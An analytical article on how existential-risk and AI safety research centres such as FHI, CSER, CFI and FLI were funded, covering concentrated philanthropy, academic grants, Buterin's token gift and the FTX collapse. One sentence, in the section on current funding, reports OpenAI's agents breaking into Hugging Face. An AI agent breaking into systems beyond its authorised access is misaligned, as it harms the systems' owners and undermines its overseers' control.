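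It does fit another of Todd's guesses. Good Ventures had stopped funding some kinds of work that year, and he thought that groups it would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available money. If so, Good Ventures supplied the other three-quarters, all of it to groups it was willing to fund. Its share of those groups' income would then be 75 percent even if they also received all the other donors' money, and 86 percent if they received half of it.

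The *AI safety funder bulletin* has newer estimates, from which the shares and H, the sum of the squared shares, are calculated. Apart from Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest entries are Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors; the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI; and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit.

| AI safety grants | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
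|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Others | about $30m | about $50m |
| Total | about $555m | about $1,780m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |
| H | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Funding in 2025 was about as concentrated as if the field had 1.8 equal-sized funders. For 2026, the figure rises to 2.6. Both estimates are rough. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient gives to other grantmakers on the list, and Longview's 2026 figure is its first half-year doubled. The estimates also exclude funding from governments and AI companies, and funding for work on pandemics or nuclear war that is unrelated to AI.

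The $1bn figure for Coefficient's AI safety funding looks too high. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give about $2bn across all causes in 2026. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that it had already committed $1bn of that to GiveWell's recommendations in global health. Spending another $1bn on AI safety would leave nothing for farm animals, housing or scientific research. If the true figure were $700m, Coefficient's share would fall to 47 percent.

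Counting grantmakers also overstates the number of donors. Moskovitz supplied about $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which together with Tallinn's share exceeds the $30m total in the table. A group with grants from both Coefficient and that fund may be receiving Moskovitz's money through each.

### Where the money goes now

In March 2025, eleven months after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant to Oxford. The grant was £4,251,555 over four years for a technical program within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. It supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty whose technical analysis can help in governing AI. The grant averages a little over £1m a year, roughly what all of FHI spent in 2017, but it covers a much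 narrower subject.

Much larger sums go to independent nonprofits. In November 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient had helped to start, received $36m, about as much as all the grants to FHI and GPI listed above combined. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyze the breach. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes the funder's 2026 call for people to start more such groups.

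### The case for one large funder, and the case against

FHI's early struggle to pay its bills shows why a center might welcome such a donor. Open Philanthropy could give money for general support, and by default Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports, whereas the EU required set deliverables from ENHANCE. A recipient spends about 20 hours on an application. A foreign university would wait perhaps four to six months from the start of a typical investigation to payment, which is reasonable for a grant of several million pounds but slow for a small group about to miss its payroll.

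Expertise is a second advantage. Open Philanthropy argued that when many people must understand the case for a grant, funders tend to favor projects with easily checked evidence, and that a few well-informed people can take longer-term risks. Beckstead, who investigated the first large grants to both FHI and GPI, knew the field from working in it. But FHI was also his former employer. The published reservations suggest that he still saw its faults, though an outsider might have questioned the case for Bostrom harder.

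The best argument for concentrated funding may be its record of supporting unfashionable subjects. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that AI safety seemed "a lot weirder" when his organization took it up about ten years ago. He thinks philanthropy should pay for causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack the support of a majority of voters or a market. Events since then support him on AI. But a single funder supports only the unusual ideas it likes, and there are few other funders for the rest. Todd estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' reach had to meet a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in the 2024 round.

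Coefficient also finds most of its recipients itself, so it can miss people it has never heard of. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the managers of a smaller fund open to all applicants expect a good part of their best grants to be ones they would not have known to ask for. They have an interest in promoting their fund, but Todd similarly argued that a large, overstretched staff can easily overlook small new groups. A center with no comparable funder to turn to also has reason to be careful about criticizing Coefficient.

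More donors are likely to come, though many of them may owe their money to the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinize. Berger expects AI wealth to add something like $40bn a year to American philanthropy, assuming that new donors spend a tenth of an estimated $370bn in assets each year. That wealth would come mainly from the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, and part of it now exists because Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Stan (2026) objects in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI would rise and fall with the value of AI companies if these donors funded it.

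Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He has since called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which suggests that the investment has not kept him from speaking out. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the centers' future grants will depend on Anthropic's share price.

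## What did universities, trusts and public funders pay for, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI depended on a few staff members who already knew the institute. Academic funders usually rely on reviewers who don't know the applicants. The European Research Council, which funds university research with EU money, takes proposals from every field and has outside specialists judge them. Winners get money for one described project over a fixed number of years.

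An academic grant differs from a private gift in who decides and what the center owes afterwards. Tallinn needed nobody's approval to give CSER its seed money. An academic funder wants a written proposal that can pass review by other specialists, and it expects the center to produce the papers, books or events it promised. Few of the centers' funders fit this description exactly. A company paid for some of FHI's work, one of CSER's main backers is a foundation built on an investor's fortune, and another supports research only at Cambridge.

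### FHI's European and insurance money

FHI and its neighbor, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, formed the Oxford team in ENHANCE, the EU's project on human enhancement. The team studied cognitive enhancement, such as the use of drugs to improve memory or attention. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books from FHI between November 2005 and July 2007. He concedes that researchers may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants. But FHI kept working on enhancement until about 2010, two years after the EU project ended, so the grant can't have been its only reason for studying the subject.

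The European Research Council's €2m went to a project closer to FHI's main interest, on the limits of the precautionary principle. This principle holds, roughly, that society should hold back from an activity that might do grave harm, even if the danger is unproven. It gives poor guidance when nobody can put a probability on the harm and holding back is also dangerous. FHI's project looked for better ways to decide in such cases, which include many of the technologies that worried its researchers. Presenting the project this way may have helped the bid, because decision-making under uncertainty is an established academic subject with plenty of qualified reviewers. CSER's unsuccessful bid to the same funder was for "A New Science of Existential Risk", which would probably have had few, if any, qualified reviewers.

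Amlin's £0.9m paid for work with FHI on whether insurers' shared models could endanger the whole industry, much as shared mistakes had endangered the banks in 2007–08. Insurers use mathematical models to estimate what hurricanes and other catastrophes will cost them, and much of the industry uses the same leading models. If a popular model understates the damage from a bad hurricane season, many insurers will have set aside too little money at once. The researchers also studied the biases of the people who use the models, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for systemic risk. At FHI's 2014 costs, the money would have paid for about four researchers.

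No academic panel chose this project, and Sandberg believes it was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. Amlin had a commercial interest in the answer, but a reinsurer benefits from learning about faults in the models it relies on. That interest is healthier than a weapons contractor's interest in a think tank's views on nuclear deterrence.

### How the Leverhulme Trust came to pay for CFI

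In December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity whose money came from the soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme, opened a competition for new research centers and offered each winner up to £10m over ten years. According to the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the trust wanted bold, "disruptive" work that drew on several disciplines, and was willing to accept somewhat higher risk than usual.

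Each British university could lead only one bid, so many researchers first had to win an internal contest. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a university research administrator recalled dreading the rule because of all the emails needed to run a scrupulously fair contest. Cambridge, which presumably had many candidates, chose a proposal on AI that Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped develop at CSER, and the proposal won in December 2015. CFI was one of four centers to come out of the competition, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*.

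The proposal divided the work among four universities. Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led it from Cambridge, with Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected about ten postdoctoral posts across the four, with most of the research jobs starting around April 2017. Oxford's share involved both FHI and its parent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). A later profile of CFI in the business directory village.do lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partners, so Oxford's part seems to have ended, perhaps when FHI closed.

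The first call came with what the administrator called "somewhat scant" guidelines. The Trust's rules for the next round, which closed in January 2018, are fuller, and they probably resemble the terms CFI had. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives the main ones:

- A center could get up to £1m a year for five to ten years, with a review partway through.
- At least 75 percent of the money had to go on research staff, a category that included postgraduate students and cover for professors' teaching.
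- The Trust paid no overheads, so the university had to provide offices and other support itself.
- Applicants chose their own topic, with the exception of illness, disability and medical applications.
- A center could not duplicate work that another center was already doing on a similar scale.
- The center's name had to begin "Leverhulme Centre for".
- The Trust would not normally give a second grant when the first ran out.

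If the 75 percent rule applied to CFI, it spent about £750,000 a year on research staff. At FHI's basic cost of £55,000 per researcher, that would pay for thirteen or fourteen people. That is consistent with ten postdocs and an executive director, with some money left for students.

The rule against duplication may help explain why CFI became a separate center. CSER already studied catastrophic risks from AI at the same university, and a second center on the same subject would have been hard to justify. CFI's remit was broader. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the long-term safety of AI would be "at its core", but that the center would also work on nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

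The projects followed that plan at first. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six from the launch in October 2016, including the regulation of autonomous weapons and value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually value. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists current work on feminist AI, injustice that AI makes worse, democracy and the natural environment. Leverhulme had let the applicants choose the topic, and CFI's researchers expanded the center's work well beyond existential risk during the grant.

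### What follows the £10m

Leverhulme's funding was time-limited from the start. When the grant was announced, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the founders would try to "build longer-lasting funding on top of this", so Cambridge had more than ten years to look for it. There is no sign that any one funder has replaced Leverhulme at £1m a year, and the replacement money comes from a mixture of sources.

Project grants make up part of CFI's funding. Its profile on village.do, a business directory, lists $2.2m from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, in March 2022, though a directory is weak evidence for a research grant. Cambridge is also asking philanthropists and companies to become CFI's partners, which would be a large change of funder for a center that studies AI companies' products.

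Teaching is probably the steadier part of the funding. CFI's staff run a master's degree whose students pay fees, so the university has a reason to employ people at the center even without a donor. CFI has recruited a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The job comes with a research professorship, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*.

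Cambridge could in theory apply to the Leverhulme Trust again to continue CFI. The Trust's next competition opens in February 2027 with no restriction on discipline, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*. But each university can still submit only one bid, so Cambridge would first have to choose CFI over any new proposals from within the university.

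### CSER's funding from 2012 to 2026

CSER has drawn on more than a dozen donors, mostly for a few years at a time, and has never had a grant like CFI's. Amounts in brackets are converted at the exchange rates of the time.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | £60,000 | Seed money |
| Before 2015 | Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Unknown | Workshops, grant-writing, outreach |
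| From 2015 | FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | £1m, shared with FHI | Strategic AI Research Centre |
| 2015–2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 (£1.79m) | Managing Extreme Technological Risk |
| 2019–2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 (£1.23m) | A Science of Global Risk |
| 2019–2024 | Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Salaries |
| 2019–2024 | Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, and others | Unknown | Matching gifts and new grants |
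| About 2022–2023 | FLI | $1m (£0.8m) | Director's post and general support |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 (£0.22m) | AI: Futures and Responsibility, shared with CFI |
| Permanent | Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar" endowment | A professorship |

Two sponsors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, kept the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) going around the time the European bid failed, according to the centre. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist group that gives career advice. Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had worked with Cambridge's fundraisers before.

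CSER's first large grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton founded. Price led the project, which received $2,744,668 and ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes a plan to start with a rough model of how to study and manage dangers from new technology, test parts of it, and improve it by learning what failed. CSER promised scientific papers, practical advice, and a larger community of people who took the subject seriously.

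This grant was formally restricted, but the project it funded covered most of what the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) existed to do. CSER's *Managing extreme technological risks* lists varied work under the project, including a talk on reusing big data, another on the Doomsday Clock, and a paper defending a way of assessing existential risk. A restriction this loose requires little of a center beyond reporting.

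The second Templeton grant, under Rees, was smaller, at about $535,000 a year against $915,000 for the first. The team's commitments were more specific. Under the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, it promised forecasting tools, policy proposals, a wider set of users and two books. The foundation filed both grants under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests that CSER's subject lay outside its main programs and that CSER's position as a grantee was slightly precarious.

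The two grants were made fourteen months apart, and by the time of the second, Cambridge's own Isaac Newton Trust had agreed to help with salaries. In March 2018 the trust awarded £668,145 over five years, more than the thirteen other grants from that meeting combined, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). That is about £134,000 a year, enough to pay for roughly two researchers at FHI's costs. The trustees usually require a recipient to find matching money, normally from outside the university.

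CSER did find some matching donors. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thank many donors for the 2019–2024 period, but don't give amounts or say whose gifts were the match. The donors include the investor Jeremy Grantham's family foundation, the industrialist Len Blavatnik's, and the one shared by the Cambridge entrepreneur Hermann Hauser and Pamela Raspe. Grantham's foundation exists to protect the environment, and CSER already had a research program on extreme environmental risks. The investor Luke Ding and the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital also gave.

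CSER also made its money go further by sharing staff. It reports that in 2019 it took on Ellen Quigley to study how large investors could reduce climate and biodiversity risks, and that a finance center in Cambridge's business school paid part of the cost. Jess Whittlestone worked at both CSER and CFI. Tallinn's 2024 gift went to another joint venture of the two centers, and Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI* lists the university as the recipient.

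CSER's known funding adds up to about £4.8m, or £5.8m with the whole of the grant it shared with FHI. Templeton supplied £3m of that, or 52 to 63 percent, which is similar to the Martin School's share of FHI's early money. But the total leaves out Feinberg's endowment and at least half a dozen gifts of unknown size, so CSER must have depended on Templeton less than these percentages suggest. It is impossible to tell how much less without CSER's accounts.

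### From a donor's grant to university posts

FLI's $1m is the clearest case of one gift making a post possible. CSER said the money let it pay a director for five years and that it couldn't have recruited one otherwise. That is $200,000 a year, about what a senior professor might cost with pension and other charges. The center's *CSER new Director* (2023) named Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University who had run a research program on planetary threats.

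Connelly started in July 2023. By November 2024 he was returning to Columbia as a vice dean, and CSER was looking for a successor. Its advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered an initial one-year term, full-time or part-time, and allowed a secondment from another university. CSER wanted to use the year to build a case for a permanent director. FLI's gift had funded the director's post, and it's unclear what happened to the money for the rest of the original five years.

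S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and how AI affects the way people govern catastrophic risks, became CSER's director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* still describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki, so she appears to have a permanent job to return to. She was still director in May 2026, when the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* page quoted her warning of a new nuclear arms race.

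CSER's position below director level looks firmer than it did. In 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new assistant professors, two for each of its three centers. CSER's are Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. CFI's are Dorian Peters, who specializes in designing technology for health and wellbeing, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral decisions and AI's effects on society. All were to teach that academic year.

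The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page from 2026 also lists several assistant research professors, including Shahar Avin at CSER. At Cambridge, an assistant professor usually holds a teaching post on the university's payroll, while an assistant research professor more often depends on grants. CSER therefore has a small core of staff who should keep their jobs if any one donor leaves, but its other staff may not.

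Donors still matter to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its fundraising appeal, *Support us*, lists postdoctoral researchers among the things a gift can pay for and adds that "None of this would be possible without the backing of donors." In September 2026 the University of Cambridge was still collecting gifts for the center by card and direct debit through its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page.

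### What academic money gives a center, and what it costs

The main benefit of funding from these sources is credibility. A European Research Council grant is harder to dismiss than money from Musk or Tallinn, which a skeptic can attribute to rich technologists worrying about strange things. The council's reviewers had no particular attachment to FHI and had plenty of other proposals to choose from. CFI needed the approval of both Cambridge and the Leverhulme Trust. It was led by a philosopher and won one of four places in a competition where many of the first-round bids came from the physical and life sciences.

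Outside reviewers who don't know a center's staff are also more likely than a former colleague such as Beckstead to question the center's basic assumptions.

But peer reviewers can also reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, and some funders worry enough about this to award grants partly by lottery. Avin's 2018 paper *Mavericks and lotteries* identifies three funding programs, in New Zealand and Germany, that aim to encourage novel ideas and now use a lottery as part of the selection. Existential-risk centers have had mixed results with peer review. The same European funder rejected CSER's bid and accepted FHI's, so a center that relied on that funder alone would have been taking a large risk.

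Most grant applications fail. In one round of Leverhulme's early-career fellowships, more than 750 people applied for 100 places. Applications take months to prepare, and academic funders don't pay for the time spent on unsuccessful ones. At CSER, Tallinn, Wage and Elenowitz helped pay for the work of applying, which is partly why the center at Cambridge received academic funding.

How narrow a project is depends on who wrote the proposal. Amlin paid for work on one industry's models, whereas Templeton's first grant let CSER do nearly anything within its remit. A center that writes its own broad proposal gives up little freedom, but few funders will accept one that broad.

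A fixed term is partly an advantage, since everyone knows when the funding will end. Tallinn can change his mind in any round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but CFI could plan around 2026 from the day it won its grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought ten years was long enough for talented people to expect lasting careers in the field, and this may have been the best thing about the Leverhulme money. Each Templeton grant lasted three years, which offers researchers much less job security.

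In 2025 CSER advertised an even shorter job, for a research assistant to work 22.2 hours a week for twelve months, according to the jobs site Bright Network. The duties included research proposals, and the advertisement offered the chance to practice grant-writing, so the assistant could spend part of the year seeking money to extend the job.

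## What did cryptocurrency fortunes give, and what happened when FTX collapsed?

In 2020 FLI took in $482,479 and paid no salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu tokens with a quoted value of $665.8m, more than a thousand times its 2020 income. CSER spent years writing applications to raise far less. Buterin sent the tokens in a hurry because he thought they would soon be almost worthless.

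Money from a second cryptocurrency fortune reached the field nine months later. The fortune belonged mainly to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange FTX, and it was gone by November 2022. FLI kept Buterin's money after he and the institute fell out, but many of Bankman-Fried's grantees never received what he had promised them, and some had to return what they had received.

### How Buterin came to own the tokens

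Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke and that people buy mostly in the hope of reselling it for more. An anonymous developer called Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and sent half of the supply to Buterin. Ryoshi did this to promote the coin, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. The gift also kept half the tokens off the market while Buterin held them. Ryoshi openly accepted the risk that Buterin might sell, writing that "There is no greatness without vulnerability" (Fortune, 2021).

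When the price soared in May 2021, Buterin began giving the tokens away. A fund for Covid relief in India received about $1bn worth, at the quoted price. He also gave ether, Ethereum's own currency, which was much easier to sell, to several groups that effective altruists favored. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a timeline on the movement's online forum, lists 13,292 ether for GiveWell, 1,050 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 500 for the Charter Cities Institute. One member, Greg Colbourn, thought the movement "might well have had some influence" on Buterin but wasn't sure it could claim credit. Charities in the movement then hurried to set up digital wallets that need several people's approval to move money, to be ready for the next such gift.

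The Indian gift alone amounted to a tenth of the available Shiba Inu tokens. After Buterin made it, the tokens' price fell by 33 percent, and their total quoted value dropped by nearly $4bn. Other meme coins he had given away fell too. The relief fund could hardly have sold its whole holding by then, so traders were probably reacting to expected sales.

### Why a large holding can't fetch its quoted price

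A token's quoted price is the price of its latest trade, which may have involved only a few hundred dollars. Valuing a huge holding at that price assumes that enough buyers would pay it for every token. In a thin market, where there are few buyers relative to the amount for sale, the seller uses up the best offers and then has to accept lower ones.

Automated trading pools, which handle much of the trade in small tokens, make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a pool contains T tokens and C dollars, and its program keeps the two numbers multiplied together constant. The quoted price is C/T. Ignoring fees, someone who sells q tokens to the pool receives

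C × q / (T + q)

dollars, although the quoted value of those tokens was C × q / T. The seller therefore gets a fraction T / (T + q) of the quoted value, and the fraction shrinks as the holding grows. The table shows a pool that starts with 10 million tokens and $10m, so that the quoted price is $1.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Seller receives | Share of quoted value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
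| 1 million | $1m | $0.91m | 91% | $0.83 |
| 10 million | $10m | $5m | 50% | $0.25 |
| 90 million | $90m | $9m | 10% | $0.01 |

A seller can't take out more than the $10m in the pool, however many tokens they own. The largest sale also cuts the price by 99%, so anyone still holding the token loses nearly all of its value on paper.

Buterin expected an outcome something like the one in the last row. In a post on X that AMBCrypto quotes, he said he had thought the token "would surely drop 100x in a few days" and that FLI would raise $10m to $25m at most. That is between 1.5 and 4 percent of the quoted value. A hundredfold fall would have cut the holding's value to about $6.7m, so his estimate allowed for FLI selling some of it before the price fell that far.

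Unlike the pool in the example, a real market can gain new buyers between sales. A seller who waits gives them time to arrive but risks a price collapse in the meantime. Buterin thought a collapse was close, but enough people kept buying Shiba Inu for FLI to raise roughly half a billion dollars, at least twenty times his estimate.

### How much reached FLI, and where it went

An American charity normally records a gift of tokens at its market value on the day it arrives, and records a loss if it later sells the tokens for less. FLI reported $670.5m in donations for 2021, almost all of it from Buterin, and a loss of $123.6m on sales of assets. If the whole loss came from his tokens, they brought in about $542m, or 81 percent of their recorded value.

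The true figure may be lower, because FLI lost another $90m on asset sales in 2022, and part of that loss could have come from selling the remaining tokens. If all of it did, the proceeds would be about $452m. FLI had only $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022, so the sale was over by then.

The money soon left the accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The 2021 column in the table comes from FLI's tax filing, and the 2022 column comes from financial statements that FLI submitted to the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

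| $ million | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 2.4 | 537.1 |
| Donations | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Interest and dividends | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Losses on assets and investments | −123.6 | −150.8 |
| Grants to other organizations | included below | −372.7 |
| All other spending | −16.1 | −6.3 |
| Other changes | 1.2 | 0 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 537.1 | 11.6 |

FLI lost more on its investments in 2022 than it had lost on asset sales in 2021. The 2022 loss was 28 percent of what FLI held that January, while the main US stock index fell by about a fifth over the year. The two years' losses together equal about 41 percent of the gift's quoted value.

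FLI gave away most of the remaining money as grants. The largest identifiable recipient is the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI set up in 2022 with $162.6m, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers. It is separate from Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. Another new organization, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25m and spent none of it that year, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*. The two grants make up half of the $372.7m. No grant on Kindora's list is large enough to account for the other $185m.

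FLI's leaders kept control of at least the Lightcone share. Lightcone's four directors in 2022 were all founders of FLI: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone counted only one of them as independent, according to Siviq, a site that republishes charities' tax data. The foundation ended its first year with $147.7m, mostly in publicly traded securities, after putting $10m in an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation from which it could recommend further grants.

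The Lightcone Foundation has since been returning the money as FLI needs it. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants of $21.05m and $4.25m to FLI, which closely match most of the donations FLI reported for 2024 and 2023. By 2025 the foundation was supplying 99 percent of FLI's revenue. FLI's reported net assets of $1.2m at the end of 2023 made it look like a small charity living from year to year, when it could draw on a much larger reserve at the foundation.

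The gift also made FLI a much larger organization. FLI spent about $11m in total from 2014 to 2020, but $17.4m in 2024 alone, when it had 29 employees.

### Buterin's break with FLI

In March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that FLI had turned from a broad research plan to political advocacy, and that the two were no longer closely aligned. He said his donation did not mean he agreed with the institute's current political stance on AI. According to CryptoPotato, he feared that if states and companies ended up fighting over who controls AI, big campaigns of this kind could provoke a worldwide backlash or push countries toward authoritarianism.

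FLI had become more political. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it published another, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. FLI had also pressed for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems.

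Its spending had changed less than its public image. In 2024, 43 percent of its budget went to grants, 11 percent to advertising and less than 2 percent to lobbying fees, according to the filing that Siviq republishes. The highest-paid contractor was Mithril Security, which received $1.45m for research on securing computing hardware. Grants also funded research on the consequences of nuclear war and work with an academic AI safety center in Berkeley.

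But the budget understates FLI's advocacy. American tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence particular legislation, which excludes many public campaigns. A communications firm received $1.12m and a law firm $439,000 for "strategic and lobbying consulting". Some grants went to campaign groups such as Encode, which works on AI policy. Buterin was therefore right that FLI had taken up politics, although it hadn't given up research.

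It is harder to say whether that was a mistake. Buterin's fear is serious, because a government persuaded that AI is dangerous might take control of it, or license a few large companies and shut out everyone else. FLI shares at least part of that concern. One of its grant programs is on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and it argues that the race among AI companies can itself concentrate power. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about whether public campaigns reduce or increase the danger. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, as FLI's leaders believe, research grants alone would be a poor response.

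By 2026 the argument could not affect Buterin's gift, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls "unconditional". He had no board seat and no later installment to withhold, and FLI had enough capital that it didn't need to ask him for more. A donor who restricts a gift to research can complain if the charity spends it on advertising, though in the United States it is usually a state attorney general who can take the complaint to court. Buterin had set no restriction that FLI could break, so he could only say publicly that he disagreed.

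Open Philanthropy and Tallinn kept more control over their gifts by committing money in stages. Buterin could have asked for similar terms, but negotiating them would have taken time, and he expected the tokens to lose nearly all their value within days. He also thought he was giving $25m at most, which happens to be the size of the grant program that FLI announced with his money in July 2021. A donor might reasonably give that much without conditions but want some say over half a billion dollars.

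FLI regards the lack of conditions as the gift's main advantage, since it helps to "guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise". When its largest donor publicly rejected its strategy, FLI had no financial reason to change course because the gift was unconditional.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. In 2019 he co-founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future. The fund aimed to give at least $100m that year, and its team said it might give as much as $1bn.

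Nick Beckstead, formerly of FHI, left Open Philanthropy to run the foundation. Its advisers included William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped found effective altruism. The people deciding where FTX's money should go therefore already knew the centers' work.

The Future Fund committed money much faster than its predecessors. In the four months to the end of June 2022, it committed about $132m through more than 250 grants and investments. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $111m in the six years from 2019 to 2024.

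It managed this partly by giving grantmaking budgets to many people outside the staff, called regrantors, who each had their own contacts. A regrantor who knew a promising researcher could recommend a grant without waiting for a formal application. The staff then checked the proposal, mainly for legal problems and possible harm, and usually approved it.

Regranting did not spread the financial risk. A researcher and a neighboring center might have dealt with different regrantors, but both relied on FTX.

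FTX failed in November 2022, after the news site CoinDesk reported on its close ties to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of that money. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

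A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The jury accepted that he had taken customers' deposits, so some of the money he had presented as his own to give belonged to other people.

### Had the five centers taken FTX money?

FLI almost certainly took no money from the Future Fund. In 2022, the only year the fund operated, FLI received $21,898 in donations from all sources. It had little reason to apply, since it began that year with more than $500m in the bank.

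Oxford had frozen FHI's fundraising, so the institute would have had difficulty receiving a grant. A regrantor might still have made a grant to a staff member personally, which would not appear in the institute's accounts.

It is less clear whether GPI, CSER and CFI received FTX money. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* doesn't mention them, but it names only a few recipients. None of the three appears to have relied on FTX as a main funder, since GPI had Open Philanthropy, CFI had the Leverhulme Trust and CSER had a mixture of donors. Multi-year funding already agreed with other donors probably protected these centers better than any judgment about Bankman-Fried's character.

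The New York Times reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530m to over 70 AI-related organizations. This total overstates the field's exposure, because $500m of it bought shares in Anthropic, then a young AI company. The other organizations received or were promised about $30m in total. Cornell University received $1.5m, and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, received $1.25m. A grant of that size could still be most of a small research group's annual budget.

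FTX's bankruptcy estate, which gathered what was left for the creditors, sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for more than $1.3bn. Research centers had given FTX nothing that the estate could sell in return for their grants, so to recover a grant the estate had to ask for the money back.

### How a clawback works

Before a company goes bankrupt, its managers may give away money that should have gone to its creditors. American law lets the bankruptcy estate demand some of that money back, even from a recipient who did nothing wrong. The FTX estate could make such a claim against a research center that had received an FTX grant.

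1. **The estate checks the date.** Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code reaches back two years before the bankruptcy filing, in this case to 11 November 2020. The estate can also use state law, which typically reaches back four years. FTX was founded in 2019, so four years would cover every gift it ever made.
2. **The estate shows that the gift was a fraudulent transfer.** The term is misleading, because there are two versions and only one involves an intention to cheat. In the first, the giver meant to keep money from creditors. In the second, the giver was insolvent, meaning that it owed more than it owned, and received much less than fair value in exchange. A donation easily meets the second half of that test, because the donor gets nothing back that creditors could use.
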